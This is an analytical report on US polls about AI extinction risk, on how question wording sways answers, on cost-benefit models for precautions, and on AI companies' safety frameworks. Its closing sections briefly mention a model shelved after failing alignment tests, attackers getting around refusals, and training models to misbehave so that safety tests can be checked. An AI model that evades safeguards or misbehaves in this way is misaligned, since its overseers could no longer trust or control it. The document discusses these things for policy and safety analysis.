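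The table also includes a poll from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample size comes from a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April, 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you, if at all, that AI will end the human race? | 45% concerned, 38% not, 18% not sure |
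| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
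| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned, 25% not |

More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys compared by the research site Our World in Data, though the surveys worded their questions differently. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said harm and 34% good. When Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* allowed "mixed" as an answer about AI's effect on society, most people chose it, leaving 35% negative and 10% positive. Gallup and Bentley University also let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults said it does more harm than good.

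Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos runs these surveys online, and in countries such as India its samples tend to be richer and better educated than the population, which may explain some of the difference.

### Worry, likelihood, priority and policy

Fewer Americans worry about AI causing human extinction than about its ordinary harms. In YouGov's spring poll, 81% were at least somewhat concerned about misleading fake videos and audio, 80% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, and 76% about the loss of jobs. Of the 15 ordinary harms listed, the reinforcement of society's biases concerned the fewest people, at 65%, while 45% were concerned about the end of the human race.

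People are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In the same poll, 46% expected its effects on society to be negative, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Most respondents (64%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but 36% of those with jobs were concerned that it would cost them their job or cut their hours or pay. People who see AI mainly as a problem for others may sincerely call it serious but rarely think about it.

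Answers about likelihood depend heavily on the question format. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time, and 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. YouGov (2025) instead asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes from a list, and 16% picked AI, 55% nuclear war and 2% aliens. The limit of three forces people to choose, even if they would rate every danger as likely when asked about each separately.

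The three-choice limit also creates distortions. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, while only 12% of Republicans did. Democrats may have been just as worried about AI but had fewer choices left for it.

Questions about priority show the same contrast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents can call any number of goals important, and similar numbers said the same about protecting workers. To name AI as a top-two issue, though, a voter has to rank it above nearly everything else, including the cost of living.

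In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Jain's title says that this quarter "don't care", but they may expect extinction in the distant future or think no politician can prevent it. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Some may also have said "likely" without giving it much thought. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed a similar puzzle with climate change: over half of the young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but support for Europe's green parties had not surged.

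Support for AI regulation is broad and does not depend on a fear of extinction, since people who worry about fake videos or their jobs also have reason to want it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

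Opinion is less settled on particular laws. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI. But when asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% in favour and 30% not sure. Legislators can therefore infer little from the majority for "more regulation" about which bill the public would support.

### How the question shapes the answer

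Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points above YouGov's 45%, but some of the gap comes from the questions, so it doesn't show that fear of extinction rose by that much between April and September. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would bring about "the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A threat that people managed to defeat would fit Quinnipiac's description but not YouGov's.

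YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to about 54%, which closes roughly a third of the gap between the two polls. Many people have no firm view on human extinction, and if a poll gives them no easy way to say so, they will answer that they are concerned or unconcerned.

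Just asking about a danger can make it seem more worrying, as it may have done in the surveys of researchers. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post considered YouGov a reputable pollster but thought its "how concerned" wording probably biased the results. YouGov does add "if at all", which makes it easier for people to say they aren't concerned. The order of answers can also matter, because some people favour whichever they see first. For this reason, when Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, it switched the order of the two answers for some respondents.

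*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a fifth of respondents agree with anything, and the rest are evenly split on whether AI risk should be a global priority. Then 60% will agree that it should be, and if the pollster reverses the statement, 60% will agree that it should not. The pollster could detect this bias by giving each version to half of the sample.

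The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* is vulnerable to this bias, and it also compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which people already fear. In June 2023, days after the statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to about 2,400 American adults, of whom 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The researchers asked separately how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Without those questions, readers could easily have assumed that most of the 59% expected a catastrophe.

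Rethink Priorities also asked people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Fewer people denied outright that AI could cause extinction. Counting only how many people agreed or disagreed would have grouped both as sceptics.

Even the same sentence can get quite different results. A month later, YouGov put that sentence to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and 70% agreed. In the institute's polling, 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. "Could eventually" covers any possibility at any date, so the 76% is consistent with Rethink Priorities' 22%.

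### Did the events of September 2026 change opinion?

The best test would ask similar samples identical questions just before and just after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Our World in Data (2026) notes that few surveys allow comparisons of opinion on AI over time, and none of the main polls was designed for this test. Quinnipiac's question about harm comes close. In March, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That was 11 points more than a year earlier, but the figure had barely changed by late September, when it was 53%.

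Views on the pace of AI did not clearly change either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Axios observed during the panic that Americans had already been turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

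The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly has held steady overall, but Democrats and Republicans may have moved in opposite directions. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did. The two pollsters use different methods, which may explain some of the change. But Donald Trump also publicly opposed a slowdown between the two polls, and his supporters may have followed him.

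Liberals and conservatives are similarly divided in their concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September.

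Some of this increase came before Coxon's resignation. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of all Americans told YouGov in late 2024 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, nine points below the figure for spring 2026. The polls published straight after the resignation had no earlier version for comparison. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both appeared on 16 September and may well describe the same poll. The Express Tribune article says about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The September debate probably added to a fear that was already growing, mainly among liberals, and had little effect on feelings about AI in everyday life.

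News can change public opinion on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT had just become popular, and the extinction statement appeared between those dates. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, even though AI models have improved greatly.

### An evening at Harvard

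On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

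Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They answered the basic extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, but Kestin and Soares added the assumption that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, and the analysis treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

Their mean estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, and it rose to 56.9% afterwards. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

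The event probably persuaded some newcomers, at least for the evening, but nobody asked the audience again a month later. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The wide ranges make the size of the change uncertain too, because someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

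The 50% figure does not show what the public thinks, because people who attend an evening talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are unlikely to be typical. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk*. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% in the AI Policy Institute's national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The audience was therefore far from typical even of the university's own students, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. If ten times as many people had come for the same reason, the average would have been more precise but no more representative.

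Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not, so the audience's knowledge of the subject does not explain why its estimates started high. Whatever brought people to the event seems to have mattered more.

### Is the public simply more fearful than the experts?

On everyday questions about AI, the public is more worried than experts are. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to the public and to about 1,000 American AI experts, most of whom it found through conference programmes. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 11% were more excited than concerned. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% more excited. The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64%, compared with 39% of experts). Experts may understand the technology better, but they also have well-paid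 careers in it, so their optimism about jobs may partly reflect their own prospects.

The difference largely disappears when the subject is extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, as were 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. In the late 2024 poll, concern about AI in particular was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about it (49%) than among the public (36%). In 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did.

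These comparisons are evidence against the idea that people fear extinction only because they do not understand AI. But the comparisons do not show that knowledge causes the fear, since worried people have more reason to read about AI, and frequent users are often young. People who have worked in technology are also not necessarily AI experts.

Numerical estimates do not suggest that the public is more afraid of AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, college graduates gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, slightly below the AI experts' 3%. The graduates' answer fell to almost nothing when the format changed, so it is too unstable to show that the public is less afraid.

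The public and researchers also seem to agree that the greater danger comes from people using AI maliciously. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. When University College London asked AI researchers for their greatest worry, malicious use came first too.

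## When does it make sense to prepare for an unlikely disaster?

Preparing for an unlikely disaster makes sense when the preparation costs less than the harm it prevents on average. The disaster does not have to be likely, so people who disagree about the danger from AI can still agree on some precautions.

The risk researcher Seth Baum, in *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018), argued for preparing by comparing AI with asteroids. In the 1990s the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids, although the chance of one hitting the Earth is only about 1 in 5,000 per century. Baum thought the chance of a catastrophe from AGI over the next century could be as high as 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10. He had counted 45 projects in 30 countries trying to build AGI and thought it unwise to assume that all would fail, though he took the sceptics seriously and called them distinguished scholars.

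The comparison with asteroids shows why people should not ignore a risk merely because it is small, but it does not show what to do about AI. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from craters and orbits, while Baum's figures for AI are based on the pace of research and the worries of experts. Tracking asteroids is also cheap and clearly works. To judge a precaution against AI, people need to know how much it would lower the risk and what it would cost.

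### The expected-loss rule

Economists usually say that a measure is worth its cost when:

cut in probability × loss > cost

How much preparation would reduce a risk matters more than how large the risk is. There is no reason to spend anything trying to reduce a 10% risk if nobody can lower it, but halving a 0.1% risk may be worth a great deal.

To compare lives with money, governments use the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it from what people pay for products that make them slightly safer, such as bicycle helmets, or from the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

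Suppose a disaster would kill a tenth of the 330 million people in the United States, and a measure would lower its chance by 0.01 percentage points. On average, the measure would save 33 million × 0.0001 = 3,300 lives. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the measure would be worth up to about $47 billion.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rule to specific precautions. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance that one of these kills at least 5 billion people within a century. For an American alive today, this means about a 1% chance of dying that way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They think the US government could fund a package of precautions for less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype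 vaccines, safer laboratories, early detection of new diseases and research on AI safety.

If the package lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, a deliberately low figure, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted by 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion.

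The 0.1-point figure is the weak point of the calculation because it is a judgement, not a measurement. On these cautious assumptions, the package would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points. With the figures they consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, so their calculation is mainly an argument for preparing for pandemics. Those preparations would still help if somebody used AI to design a disease.

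### Fast progress against slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of a 2% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 with slow progress, and 10% with rapid progress. If a catastrophe killed 10% of 8 billion people, 800 million would die. The extra eight percentage points therefore amount to roughly 64 million expected deaths.

On the benefit side, experts expected rapid progress to prevent about 1.1 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If it prevented that many every year from 2050 to 2100, the total would be about 55 million. The two totals are so close that factors left out of them could easily change which is larger.

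The estimate of 64 million expected deaths is a minimum, because the panel's definition of a catastrophe requires the death of at least 10% of humanity. If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, the estimate would rise to 320 million. Rapid progress might also do harm without killing anybody. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

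The count of benefits is even less complete. Experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher if progress is rapid. Suppose each death in a catastrophe means 40 lost years of life. Then 64 million deaths would mean about 2.6 billion lost years, or only about four months for each of the world's 8 billion people. Even 320 million deaths would mean about 19 months per person. If rapid progress lengthened the average life worldwide by more than 19 months, the years gained would exceed the years lost.

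Medians also can't be reliably added or subtracted. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 8% if progress is slow, and at 2%, 10% and 12% if it is rapid. The medians differ by eight points, but the experts' individual increases are one, eight and four points, with a median of four. An expected death toll should use means instead.

Finally, a conditional forecast does not show what causes what. Rapid progress might happen because companies and governments are racing recklessly, and that recklessness would be dangerous in itself. Slowing AI down might then remove only part of the extra risk. The calculation does not establish whether rapid progress is good on balance, but lowering the 10% without giving up the cures would save at least 8 million lives on average for each percentage point.

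### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and people choose how long to use it.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Growth adds 10%, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, they value a year of life at more and more years' worth of consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

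How soon this happens depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number often written γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is about 55, which takes 40 years of growth, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

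If γ is 2, the value of extra wealth falls much faster, and well-being has an upper limit. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches ten when c is 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of about 4%. If the AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, they should never start, because the expected loss from that risk is already 12% at today's incomes.

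In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or growth rises permanently to 10%. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate. Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation for AI that raises growth to 30%. The last column of the table shows their results, and the other two show Jones's.

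| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ about 1) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| Faster (γ = 1.5) | – | – | 0.28% |
| Fast (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| Very fast (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

Halving the death rate makes such a difference because a person who is already rich gains little from more money but a lot from living another century. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

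The two models give similar answers when γ is about 1 but very different ones when it is 2. Much of the gap seems to come from an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival. With γ at 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the well-being that wealth could give them, so growth could add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The very low figures in the last column are therefore weaker evidence for caution than they seem.

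Growiec and Prettner point out that most estimates of γ are above 1, which favours caution. But those estimates describe how individuals deal with ordinary risks and savings, and the two economists admit that applying them to extinction is untested.

Jones's models also assume that people must either take the gamble or refuse it, though he acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends his model to include a pause for safety work and some economic growth that does not depend on advanced AI. Both changes make high risks harder to justify.

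### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly economic output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

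How much it makes sense to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

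He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In the main example, it falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending is only a fifth as effective.

Nobody knows how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction, so the 8.1% largely reflects the range of values Jones chose. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" and noted that its inputs are hugely uncertain. He did not think economists should abandon an important problem for lack of data. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has risen since, but even 1% of American output would be about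 $280 billion a year. Jones makes a good case for spending more, but his percentages are a poor guide to how much more, especially as there may not be enough trained researchers to use the money well.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

These calculations all require probabilities, but experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Economists speak of *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to model the problem. The table compares three policies using invented scores from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best possible future).

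| Policy | Score if AI is safe | Score if AI is dangerous | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Add safeguards | 90 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

People who use *expected value* weight each score by its probability. Carrying on is best if the chance that AI is dangerous is below 20%, safeguards are best between 20% and 80%, and a halt is best above 80%. This is the most natural rule for people who trust their probabilities, but here the best option changes twice within the range of experts' estimates.

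Someone who follows the *maximin* rule compares policies only by their worst scores, and so chooses a halt however unlikely the danger is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a survey of climate economics, argues that this rule is often too conservative. It prefers *minimax regret*, which is one way to find a policy that does well across most scenarios. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as the difference between the result people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Safeguards have the smallest maximum regret in the table, because they never score more than ten points below the best choice.

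Planning for several scenarios can mean doing more. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used 100 versions of climate-economics models to look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for errors in the models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

Both rules are awkward to apply when one possible outcome is extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether governments should sign the treaty against superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. If they wrongly refuse, humanity could go extinct. If they wrongly halt development, their countries lose its economic and medical benefits and may fall behind others that cheat. Maximin seems to favour signing, but a country that cheats might still build a superintelligence that kills everyone. The worst case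 would then be the same whether or not governments sign, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either choice.

The choice that minimizes the largest regret depends on how bad people think extinction is. Suppose extinction scores −1,000 instead of 0, and the safeguards fail completely if AI is dangerous. The largest regret would then be over 1,000 for safeguards but still 50 for a halt, so a halt would be the better choice by this rule. Safeguards are a sensible compromise only if there is good reason to think they would work.

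### Why irreversible mistakes are different

Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 300. Deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. If a year of testing costs 10 and shows for certain whether the system is safe, waiting and deploying it only if it passes is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 on average.

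If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after losing only 20, deploying it immediately would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when people cannot undo the harm. Jones cites a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a technology with large benefits can be best if some of its harms are irreversible.

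Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it, so a year spent on a test that could not tell safe systems from unsafe ones would be wasted. Delay can also do irreversible harm, especially to people who die before a cure arrives. Keeping options open is therefore a better reason to be able to stop than to stop now. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for roughly that ability.

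### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, then lowering its chance by one in a billion would save a million lives on average. A government that accepted this reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice, and anyone who wanted money for a useless project could claim that it had one chance in a billion of saving humanity.

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. According to Ronald Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Martin Weitzman argued that some outcomes are too disastrous for cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely they are. William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had assumed societies would be willing to spend unlimited amounts to avoid disaster. Some of Growiec and Prettner's results are nearly as extreme. They calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption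 every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even when γ is only 1.

Shulman and Thornley agree that arguments from the huge number of future people would justify too much. Governments that followed them could have to build sealed underground colonies and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley instead count only benefits to people in the ordinary way, which limits the size of the possible loss. With 8 billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. At the American value of $14.2 million per life, that reduction is worth about $114 million, a large sum but not enough to justify reorganising society.

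This deals with the vast losses but not with the invented probabilities. Nobody can tell whether a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction or of causing it. It is sensible to also require evidence that a measure works at some step people can check. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether a new safety test catches it.

The objection also applies less to AI than it may seem. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 260, is far higher than the asteroid risk that Congress acted on.

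### The cost of delay

Precautions that slow AI down may lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive today will eventually die, but superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

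Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give survivors 1,400. Building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. This does not make a 97% risk acceptable, since most people would surely not swap 40 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom's more detailed models account for the declining value of extra years and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In many of them, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

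The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to use the paper to support acceleration, even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it might form part of a more complicated view. The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses her own operation, while a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would refuse.

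Even so, Bostrom is right that delaying superintelligence has a downside. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. By a rough calculation, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would then save more of the people alive today than would die because of it. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by just 0.075 points.

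Under the generous assumption, someone who puts the risk at 10% should support the delay if it would remove about a thirteenth of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.38% should oppose the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not justify it. Two people who value lives in the same way can therefore disagree about a pause. Many precautions do not involve this trade-off. For example, developers can protect a model from theft without delaying medical research.

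### Could preparation make people careless?

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that better safety techniques may not lower the total risk, because developers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of each deployment from 1% to 0.5%, but the company using it deploys three systems instead of one. Its total risk rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

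This is a reason to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each model, but a weak reason to forgo safeguards, since the company might have deployed all three systems anyway. The danger of complacency is also greatest for measures that make AI look safe enough to release. Vaccine stockpiles, by contrast, give a developer much less of an excuse to release a dangerous model.

### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

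The expected-loss rule can help sort measures by how worried people have to be to support them. The table shows how much a measure would have to lower the chance of human extinction to be worth its cost to the United States. It values 330 million American lives at $14.2 million each and ignores discounting. The last two columns show what share of the total risk the measure would have to remove, using the estimates for 2100 that superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) gave in the 2022 tournament.

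| Cost | Cut needed, in percentage points | Share of a 0.38% risk | Share of a 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0002 | 0.06% | 0.007% |
| $400 billion | 0.009 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1% of output for ten years ($2.8 trillion) | 0.06 | 16% | 2% |
| 10% of output for ten years ($28 trillion) | 0.6 | More than all of it | 20% |

The first row is roughly what Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety and governance over a decade. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should still support spending that much if it eliminates more than about 1/1,800 of the risk. Testing models before release, reporting serious incidents and protecting models from theft also seem justified at low estimates of the risk, provided they cost billions and not trillions, and they would help against smaller disasters too.

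The case for preparing for pandemics does not depend on believing in an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost.

A long halt makes sense only if the estimated danger is much higher. If a ten-year halt reduced American growth by one percentage point a year, the country would lose about $15 trillion of output over the decade. To justify that loss, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.33 percentage points, which is nearly all of the superforecasters' estimate but only about a ninth of the experts'. The required reduction would be larger if lost medical advances were counted, and smaller if foreign lives or future generations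 were. A pause of a few months would cost far less, so people with moderate estimates could reasonably support one if they expected it to produce useful safety research.

Some expensive measures need cheap preparation years ahead. Governments could not enforce a halt to AI development without inspectors who can find large computing sites and work out what the computers are doing. A government that wants to be able to enforce one in 2030 has to start training inspectors before it knows whether it will need them. For the same reason, Baum warned in 2018 against leaving preparations to the last minute.

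## What have AI companies committed to do before a disaster?

The leading AI companies have promised to test their models for a few especially dangerous abilities, and to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that has those abilities. Their promises to stop work if the safeguards are not ready are less firm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whether or not its rivals did. But later that year OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests.

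Companies set out these commitments in *safety frameworks*, published policies that state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. The rules are meant to be set early, because managers who have just spent heavily on a model will easily find reasons to release it.

### From threshold to release

For example, a model crosses the first capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Just repeating what is in textbooks would not meet this threshold.

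The company then has to measure how much the model helps. Evaluators can give two similar groups of volunteers the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and ask experts to mark the results. If 10% of the volunteers without the model produce a workable plan and 40% of those with it do, the model helps substantially. The evaluators should use a version that does not refuse, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They cannot let anybody build the weapon, so they have to judge how far a good plan would take a real attacker.

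A poor test can miss some of a model's abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. For this reason, companies often add safeguards when they cannot rule out an ability.

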